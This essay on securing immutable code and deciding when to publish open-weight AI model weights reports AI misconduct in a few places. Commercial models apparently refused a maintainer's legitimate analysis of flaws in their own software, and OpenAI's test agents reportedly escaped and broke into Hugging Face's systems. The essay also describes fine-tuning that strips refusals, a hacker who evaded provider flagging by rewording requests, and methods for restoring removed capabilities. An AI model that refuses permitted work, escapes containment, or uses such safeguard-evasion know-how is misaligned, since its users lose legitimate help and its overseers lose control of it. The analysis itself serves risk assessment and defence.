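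**The compiler may be wrong.** Developers write a contract in a readable language, and a compiler translates it into bytecode, the instructions that the blockchain runs. Several pools on the exchange Curve were meant to use one lock for every function that moved money, so that nobody could start one operation before another had finished. Three versions of the Vyper compiler gave each function a separate lock instead. In July 2023, attackers used this flaw to take tens of millions of dollars. The source code was correct on this point, so a proof about it that assumed a correct compiler would have succeeded despite the flaw. The remedy is to verify the bytecode itself, as Baek did for a later Curve pool whose lock works.

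**Something outside the contract may misbehave.** Suppose the example contract accepts a token that deducts a fee from every transfer. The contract would record a deposit of 100 but receive only 99, so the last depositors to withdraw could not get all their money out. Baek's results on the value of shares in Uniswap, another exchange, assume that the traded tokens behave properly, and no proof shows that any real token does.

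The blockchain can change too. Baek's proofs cover the rules that Ethereum has used since May 2025 and will not automatically extend past its next upgrade. An earlier upgrade allowed ordinary user accounts to contain code, but some old contracts had been written on the assumption that this was impossible. The security company Cantina reports several attacks on unchanged contracts that relied on this assumption.

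Proofs seem to work where developers apply them. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes had an AI agent attack a verified compression program with 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found a serious one in the underlying software, which the proofs assumed was correct. It also found a way to crash a part of the program that nobody had verified.

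### AI reviewers and bug bounties

An AI review is cheap enough to repeat after every change. Peng and colleagues found that AI agents reliably catch familiar mistakes, such as missing access controls and numbers that overflow, but are weaker on flaws that depend on a particular contract's purpose. The agents also produce false alarms, which the usual benchmarks don't count, so a person has to sort the findings. Repairs need checking too. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), one model's fixes blocked nearly every attack but almost always broke the contract for ordinary users.

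AI may help more by making the other checks practical. The security company Trail of Bits spent six months having AI agents build analysis tools and a formal model before it reviewed Miden, a new system for running programs and proving that they ran correctly. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, reports that the tools exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds. The work also produced 95 machine-checked proofs.

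A bug bounty pays outsiders who report a flaw privately. They have different habits and tools from the hired auditors and may find what the auditors missed. But once the contract is immutable, a report can lead only to a public warning, which also alerts thieves. A bounty is therefore most useful while the developers can still replace the code.

The reward also has to compete with the amount an attacker could steal. A $100,000 bounty is attractive when the contract holds $200,000, but much less so when it holds $50 million. Some attackers would not accept a reward of any size. According to The Record, the analysis company Chainalysis attributed $2 billion of the $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 to hackers connected to North Korea's government.

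### Hiding the source code

Some developers keep a contract's source code private, hoping to slow attackers down. The bytecode is still public, and tools called decompilers can turn it back into readable code.

In January 2026, an attacker exploited the Truebit protocol, which lets people outsource heavy computation and had been running since April 2021. The contract that sold Truebit's tokens had an addition in its pricing code that could overflow, and the attacker used this to get tokens for free. The loss was 8,535 ether, or about $26 million, and according to Cantina the attack cost less than $40. The developers had not published the contract's source, but Cantina located the flaw afterwards with a decompiler. It found no public audit of the contracts. Overflow is one of the mistakes that automated reviewers now catch most reliably.

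Secrecy may have helped Truebit for a while, since the flaw lasted almost five years. Attackers have some reason to prefer published code, as Xiao and colleagues did when they chose contracts to scan. But delaying an attack does little for a contract meant to run indefinitely. Secrecy also discourages honest researchers, who can earn a bounty more easily by reading public code.

### A cap on the money at stake

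The last precaution is to release the contract with a limit on how much it can hold. The contract rejects any deposit that would take the total above, say, $500,000 worth of ether. The limit doesn't remove flaws, but it limits the loss from any attack that exploits them, including kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

Capping how much money a contract can hold is unlikely to keep attackers away. In the scan by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-5 found flaws at a cost of about $1,700 each, and any contract worth using will hold more than that.

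The difficult decision is when to raise the cap. Truebit shows that years without a theft are weak evidence of safety. Several rounds of review that find nothing new, each using stronger models than the last, would be better evidence. But if the developers write a schedule of increases into an immutable contract, the cap will rise whatever those reviews find. If they give someone a key to control the cap, that person can respond to bad news, but users have to trust whoever holds the key. A key that can only adjust the cap, and can't move deposits or block withdrawals, is a reasonable compromise.

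In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) objects to the whole idea of smart contracts because he considers a human process to be a security feature. An initial period with a low cap on funds answers part of this objection, since people can still step in before much money is at risk.

### Can the developers find every flaw first?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders can win because "the defects are finite" and AI is making it possible to find them all. Attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw, while defenders had to protect everything. If AI makes all flaws easy to find, that advantage shrinks.

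In some ways, the argument suits an immutable contract better than a browser. Firefox keeps gaining new code, which brings new flaws, but a frozen contract doesn't. The contract's developers see the code first and know what it is supposed to do. They can also use the best closed models months before open-weight models catch up.

On the other hand, defenders have to finish searching for flaws before release. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly, which is impossible with an immutable contract.

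Better models are the most obvious threat to the argument. Mozilla's work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox. Within a few months, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found 271 more. The second search may also have been more thorough, and Firefox is vastly larger than any contract. Still, if Mozilla had frozen the browser after the first search, all 271 flaws would have been permanent.

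Developers can reduce this risk by waiting. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, rescanned a system called OpenVM as soon as newer models came out. Their AI auditor found a critical flaw, which people confirmed and the maintainers fixed. A contract's developers could do the same for a year while the code can still be replaced or the cap is still low. Proofs give more lasting protection, because no model, however capable, can break a property that has been correctly proved. It can only look for mistakes in the specification or in the assumptions behind the proof.

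More searching helps less when the specification is wrong, because a reviewer may see exactly what the code does and still not know that its users wanted something else. The people who will rely on the contract need to read its guarantees in plain language, since they are the most likely to notice that one is missing.

As for new kinds of attack, Mozilla reports that AI has so far found no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it doesn't expect this to change. But a change in the contract's surroundings can also make an attack possible, as happened when Ethereum let user accounts contain code, so the number of flaws is finite only as long as those surroundings stay the same.

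The finite-flaws argument is therefore convincing for a small contract that has proven properties and depends on little else. It is much weaker for a contract that relies on outside prices, other people's tokens or many features. Its developers should keep the cap low or keep the ability to change the code.

### When a boot ROM fails: checkm8

Chip designers can shrink, test, audit and verify a boot ROM in much the same way. But they can't cap the value of what people keep on their phones, so they have to design the rest of the device to limit the damage.

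In September 2019 a researcher published checkm8, which exploits a flaw in the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips. The flaw affected every iPhone from the 4S to the X, along with some other Apple devices. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the vulnerability centre CERT/CC, concluded that only replacing the device would guarantee protection. Apple had already fixed the flaw in its newer chips but was still selling the vulnerable iPhone 8. Fixing that model would have required a redesigned chip, according to Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019).

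Three things limited the damage: an attacker needed physical access to the phone, restarting the phone removed any changes to its software, and the Secure Enclave protected the user's data. The Secure Enclave is a separate processor that guards the keys to that data and slows down attempts to guess the passcode. Without the passcode or fingerprint, an attacker could not get at the information it protected. Apple had designed it with another boot ROM failure in mind. Older iPhones had no such protection, and in 2013 Trail of Bits had used an earlier boot ROM flaw to guess passcodes and reach users' data.

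In 2026, researchers disclosed a boot ROM flaw in Apple's A12 and A13 chips, which they had found about seven years after the chips came out. Apple had fixed checkm8, an earlier boot ROM flaw, in those same chips. According to SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple's Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*, the new flaw, like checkm8, does not directly expose users' data, but the researchers warned that it opens up new ways to attack the Secure Enclave. Apple's next chip, the A14, does not have the flaw, but owners of the older phones can get the fix only by buying a newer phone.

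## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

A smart contract's developers look for flaws that would hurt its users. Before an AI model's developers publish its weights, they need to know the worst that future users could do with it, because even a model that works exactly as intended can be dangerous if misused.

Legal duties aside, the decision has four steps. The developers measure what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards, compare this with what people can already download, and ask whether the likely victims are ready. They then choose the widest access that the evidence supports, which may stop short of publishing the weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar procedure, which the company used for Inkling, an open-weight model it released in July 2026.

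### Testing a model with its safeguards removed

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and many report how often a new model refuses. The refusal rate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. When CAISI (2026) assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it pointed out that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist manipulative prompts.

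Worst-case fine-tuning is a more realistic test. The developer trains the finished model further with an attacker's aims, to find out how dangerous the model can become. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls this kind of testing "a crucial step for open-weight releases".

OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 before publishing its model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

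The researchers compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to see what it would add to the biological knowledge people could already download. In both fields, they also compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the retrained gpt-oss stayed below o3, it was presumably below that level too.

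Retraining raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. It still scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests and only one point above it on the fourth, and it remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It usually did slightly better than the open-weight models, beating DeepSeek's model by about 3 to 5 points on average on tests by the non-profit SecureBio.

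Retraining made almost no difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. Every version scored below o3, and no model, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance what attackers could do, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The comparison probably exaggerated how far gpt-oss was ahead of the open-weight models, because the researchers did not retrain those. But they used fairly little training material and simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles. They argued that so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system, but may be feasible for a well-funded attacker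 working in private.

Thinking Machines ran its own tests on Inkling and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and another, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned Inkling to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests of dangerous abilities. The altered model remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and the company published the weights.

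This test was narrower than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines describes training Inkling to comply but not training it to get better at biology or hacking. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also gives the conclusion about dangerous abilities without the scores behind it. The conclusion is still plausible, because GLM-5.2 was already available and was stronger in related skills. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%.

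Besides capability, Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling would be easier to misuse than existing models because it handles images and sound and is easy to customise. Size also matters, because a model that is no more capable than its rivals can still add risk if many more people can afford to run it. Inkling needs 600 gigabytes of graphics memory. Two weeks after Inkling came out, the company released a smaller version that needs at least 180 gigabytes in compressed form, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

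### Marginal risk and the ratchet

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, publishing another one adds little risk. Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on which existing tools the developers compare the model with.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, published a joint assessment of the model's hacking skills. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June, scored 24%. The most serious result in this test is running any code the attacker likes on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this in 41 tasks, whereas the most capable models achieved it in 20 on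 average.

The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

The assessment was preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and they did not report retraining it to see how much more dangerous it could become.

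Kimi K3 was a clear advance over the models people could already download, though it looked weak compared with the best closed models. The first comparison matters more for a release decision, because the provider of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban the people responsible. That control is far from perfect. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged ten violations of their usage policies, and each time the hacker reworded the request.

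Once Kimi K3's weights were public, they became part of the baseline for the next release. The table gives the scores that Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists for three successive Chinese models and one closed model.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) | GLM-5.3 (August) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: attacking through browser flaws | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
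| ExploitGym: successful attacks within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 70 | 130 | 293 |

In about ten weeks, the best ExploitBench score among these open-weight models more than doubled. This is the basis of the ratchet objection that each release raises the baseline used to justify the next. Suppose developers consider a release acceptable if it adds no more than 5 points to the best existing score. Ten releases could then add 50 points, and each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk. A company could even use its own previous model as the baseline.

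Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that small increases in risk could add up to a dangerous level without any single release standing out, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A developer can do this by setting a fixed level of ability above which it will not publish a model's weights, whatever else is available. It could also measure marginal risk against the models available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier, so that recent releases don't justify a new one.

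The usual reply is that withholding a model protects nobody if others already match it. Attackers will use another model, and honest users will lose the benefits of the withheld one. Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on improving cybersecurity.

This reply is convincing when an equally capable model is available to download. It doesn't apply to the first developer to reach a new level of capability, or to one whose model is much cheaper to run. A developer who expects rivals to catch up in four months can still give defenders four months by waiting. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what defenders can do in that time.

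### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and held back the weights for two weeks. It explained in the model card that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the surprise was how much better the model also became at exploiting them.

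During the delay, Z.ai planned to test the model and strengthen its safety controls. It let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments and offered to scan code for the maintainers of open-source projects. When it published the weights on August 28, it described the two weeks as a comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

The model card includes no results from that evaluation. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a report from a German technology site, concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved. They also can't tell whether any result would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private. Z.ai had promised from the start to release them two weeks after launch, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported at the time, so the arrangement looked more like a waiting period than a test that could have stopped the release.

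The licence's one safeguard is that a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before offering the model to others as a commercial service. This affects only the largest cloud companies and does nothing to stop a criminal with a private copy. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. The model's download page has since recorded about 410,000 downloads in a single month.

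Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the announcement on August 17 by warning that open-weight models with such hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His warning could still be right even though OpenAI competes with Z.ai and OpenAI's own test agents had escaped a few weeks earlier and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

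DeepLearning.AI's article suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on a target in the ExploitBench tasks. But that is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored far higher on the same test. In Epoch AI's later work on Firefox, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks, which is also evidence against the article's suggestion. That autumn, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro brought open-weight models even closer to the best closed models.

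Some defenders had reason to welcome the release. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on the leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2. KIberblick mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in their own software. People who run GLM-5.3 themselves do not need a provider's permission for such work.

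KIberblick also argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest. The smallest compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, and anyone who can afford the hardware to run it could have paid $20 for access to a commercial model instead. That is a fair point about cost, but an attacker with a private copy also escapes the provider's monitoring, and criminals can share one expensive machine.

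### Early access for defenders

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and gathers evidence at each one before taking the next. Thinking Machines suggests starting with defenders, who use the model on the developer's servers to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Vetted defenders can also fine-tune it there to build protective tools, and vetted researchers can study its inner workings. The developer then opens the hosted model to the public, which shows how people try to misuse it, and publishes the weights last, if at all.

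Project Glasswing is a precedent for the first step, although it involved a closed model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview before any public release, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it invited about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

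Fixing the flaws proved much harder than finding them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and by May 22 maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Before these figures came out, Stanley (2026), a maintainer who coordinates vulnerability reports for large projects, had already written in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that their processes were "bursting at the seams".

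Schneier criticised Project Glasswing in June because almost none of the flaws had been patched and Anthropic had released little detail (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

 

Anthropic had partly explained this in its May update. Maintainers customarily get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained.

Judging by later figures, the 90-day period cannot account for most of the backlog. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws of every severity that it has reported to open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that the count on May 22 was 1,596 reported and 97 patched. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Even if all 629 patches had gone to the flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those flaws would still have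 been open more than five months later. The backlog is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because some of the reports were false alarms and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

Between those two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would patch roughly 45 flaws during a two-week delay. A patch protects only the people who install it, and many are slow to do so, as GitHub's customers were.

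Organisations that control their own code can do much more in two weeks. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were that fast mostly because they did not have to wait for volunteers. A short delay can therefore help a large company with early access, but it does little for a small open-source project.

Z.ai could have tied the release to repairs instead of a date. By August 14, its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and anyone with GLM-5.3's weights could search for the same ones. A developer in this position could wait until maintainers have fixed the serious flaws its model found, or until the customary 90 days have passed, which is about six times as long as Z.ai's delay. If a rival published an equally capable model in the meantime, the developer could stop waiting, since further delay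 would achieve little.

Thinking Machines admits it has not yet settled what evidence should justify each step, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. The share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched would be a reasonable first measure of readiness, at least for hacking.

### Leaving a margin for later improvements

A test on release day can use only the tools and training methods available then, and later training can make the model much more capable. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. In two months, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the number of ExploitGym tasks the model solved within two hours rose from 29 to 105. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so an outsider with enough money and skill could have attempted the same.

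OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, found in 2025 that extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison is loose. Still, a worst-case test can show only how dangerous the developer knows how to make the model at the time.

A developer can allow for this with a safety margin. Let *L* be the score at which it would consider a model too dangerous to publish, *s* the model's score in the worst-case test, and *g* the gain it expects from later tools and training. Instead of requiring only that *s* is below *L*, the developer requires that

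*s* + *g* < *L*.

Suppose a developer had set *L* at 50% on ExploitBench. Without a margin, GLM-5.2 would have passed with its score of 24.4%. With a margin of 30 points, the gain from Z.ai's further training, only models scoring below 20% would pass, so GLM-5.2 would have failed. The 50% limit is hypothetical, and one pair of models is weak evidence for the size of the margin. A developer could get a better estimate by retesting several open-weight models that are a year or two old with the best current tools and training, and using the largest gain as the margin. It should add something for errors in the test, especially when the result comes from only ten attempts or a single benchmark.

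The margin has to cover improvements only until much stronger models are free to download. After that, improving an old model gives an attacker little. But a developer that relies on this is assuming that others will publish stronger models, which is the reasoning behind the ratchet. It is safer to choose a margin that covers several years of improvements and reduce it only if defenders have demonstrably caught up.

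A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can test it again next year and publish it then, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall them if a later test gives a worse result. If a model passes without the margin but fails with it, the developer can wait, or try to remove the dangerous ability before release, for example by filtering the training data.

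## Removing dangerous capability before weights are published

A developer whose model is too dangerous to publish can try to make it worse at the dangerous task and publish that version. The change has to be in the weights, because a provider's filters do not come with a downloaded file. Users can also remove trained refusals, so the safeguard most likely to last is a gap in what the model knows or can do.

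A determined attacker can still restore the removed capability by retraining the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough retraining on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. Tamper resistance is the amount of retraining a safeguard withstands before it fails. Researchers measure it in tokens, dollars or training steps, each step being a small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of text.

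### Suppressing an ability or never teaching it

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the knowledge in place. Unlearning tries to erase that knowledge by retraining the model so that its internal processing of a dangerous subject becomes useless, while its behaviour on other subjects stays the same.

Both methods are applied after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a few hundred steps of retraining can restore an ability that developers suppressed after pretraining, at negligible cost. This is probably because such late changes leave most of the underlying knowledge in place.

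In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues tried to fix this with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the model so that the attack achieves less. They reported that TAR withstood hundreds of steps of retraining on a model with 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other groups later found that TAR struggled to resist retraining, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien's team tested a similar method instead because TAR was expensive and delicate to use.

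In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material from the training data before training, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to train the model on the subject from scratch, which should take much longer than restoring a capability it once had.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the unfiltered text, and the others on filtered versions of it.

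The filter had two stages. An AI model first drew up a list of key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the collection, passed without further checks. A second, much smaller AI model then judged the remaining documents, to keep harmless biology in the collection. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

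In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word list flagged, about 8% of those in the main collection. In another version, they used the second stage only for the final part of training, where it roughly halved the number of documents discarded.

The researchers measured the result with questions that are harmless in themselves but overlap with dangerous knowledge. On the standard multiple-choice test, a model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which a model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no decline in general knowledge outside biology, in common sense or in reading comprehension.

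The researchers then retrained the filtered models on biology documents of the kind they had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Retraining on harmless, unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly broke the unlearning method that the researchers used for comparison. A company could therefore undo that safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own work.

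This resistance is modest in absolute terms. The retraining used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that it would cost less than $100 today if the attacker already has suitable data.

Filtering also cannot stop someone from supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. Adding an unlearning method to the filtered models helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied information.

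O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because a person who can look up the information could read it themselves. This is convincing for single facts, but less so for a model that can search hundreds of papers, combine them and explain the result to a beginner. That is much closer to how people use today's models than anything the 2025 experiment tested.

### What later experiments found

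Filtering training data does not always work. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt to use it on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They conclude from the studies so far that the effects of filtering last when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, but not when they remove a niche topic or try to prevent a general tendency such as toxic language. Developers also rarely publish how much they removed or how, which makes it hard to tell why some attempts worked and others failed.

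Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Scientists use these models to predict, for example, what a mutation will do, and developers usually publish the weights. The researchers trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models.

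The researchers could restore the lost performance almost completely by retraining the models on the proteins they had removed. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79. The tests measured skill with viral proteins, which is far short of the ability to cause harm. But they clearly show that the removal was not durable, and most of the relevant protein data are public.

Recovery did take more computing in larger models. Between the two largest, the number of parameters grew about 4.6-fold and the computing needed grew three- to six-fold. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, recovery would cost up to about $80,000 for a model with 3 trillion parameters, roughly the size of Moonshot's largest. This crude extrapolation across very different models suggests that filtering could deter a casual misuser of a very large model, but not the attacker with a million dollars whom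 OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss.

A newer method adds active suppression to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed most medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

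| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

Glarou and Jaggi applied an unlearning method after filtered pretraining, and it needed only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much retraining as filtering alone at every model size. Timing therefore seems to matter a great deal. Side effects were limited, though the suppressed models became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

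The growing ratio is promising, but the largest of these models is thousands of times smaller than Moonshot's. Two million tokens is also less than 1% of the text O'Brien's team used, although the two experiments measured recovery differently, so the figures do not show which defence is stronger. O'Brien's team also tried training models on deliberately false biology, but this did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the sensitive questions.

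### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best public example of a developer removing hacking skill from a leading open-weight model. During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training text and to security exercises among the training tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

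Moonshot then compared versions on its own test. The model receives the code of real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, with a hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It passes if it uses the flaw to run code of its choice within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

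Two differences matter here:

- Filtering lowered the score by 90.5 − 81.0 = 9.5 percentage points.
- The filtered model still beat its predecessor by 81.0 − 33.3 = 47.7 points.

Without filtering, the improvement over Kimi K3 would have been 57.2 points, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of it. The simplest explanation is that most of the skill came from general coding ability. A model that gets better at reading unfamiliar code, forming a theory about how it behaves and testing that theory will also get better at exploiting that code, even if it is never trained on attacks.

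The test may understate the effect of filtering. Both versions of the model scored near the top, which left little room for a difference to show, so a harder test might reveal a wider gap. Even on this test, the share of tasks the model failed doubled with filtering, from 9.5% to 19.0%.

Moonshot also made its cuts only in the later training, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to the announcement on the Kimi website. Whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security from its original training text was presumably still in the weights. O'Brien's team, by contrast, filtered the training text from the start. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on hacking in a model of this size, and few companies could afford one.

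Outsiders cannot check the figures, because Moonshot has not published the test. The company also did not say whether retraining restores the lost skill. This omission is more serious, because tamper resistance is the main reason to prefer filtering to refusals, and an attacker might regain the 9.5 points with little retraining.

Moonshot told reporters that it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By that standard it probably succeeded, since stronger closed models already existed. But K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's tests.

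Filtering looks more useful when K3.1 Pro is compared with a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot. K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than that without filtering, but scored 81% with it. On this one measure, filtering kept the release from raising the open-weight baseline. The benefit is real but small, because a model with that score is still a capable tool for attackers.

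### Why filtering may suit biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works on precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, because a model can learn it only from a small part of that data. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology may be like this. Hacking depends more on skill, which a model can learn from almost any code.

The protein experiments and Moonshot's test illustrate the difference. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they became better at predicting the effects of mutations. With filtering, they improved 99% as much on non-viral proteins but only about 36% as much on viral ones, though that figure is uncertain (the plausible range is 13% to 60%). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro improved 83% as much at exploiting flaws as it would have without filtering. The comparison is loose, but the protein models needed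 examples from a virus family to predict its mutations well, whereas Kimi got most of its hacking skill without the material that taught hacking directly.

Feedback is also much faster in software than in biology. A program can check within seconds whether an attack worked, so a model can improve by trial and error without any text about hacking. GLM-5.3 improved through this kind of practice. In biology, someone usually has to run a laboratory experiment to find out whether an idea works.

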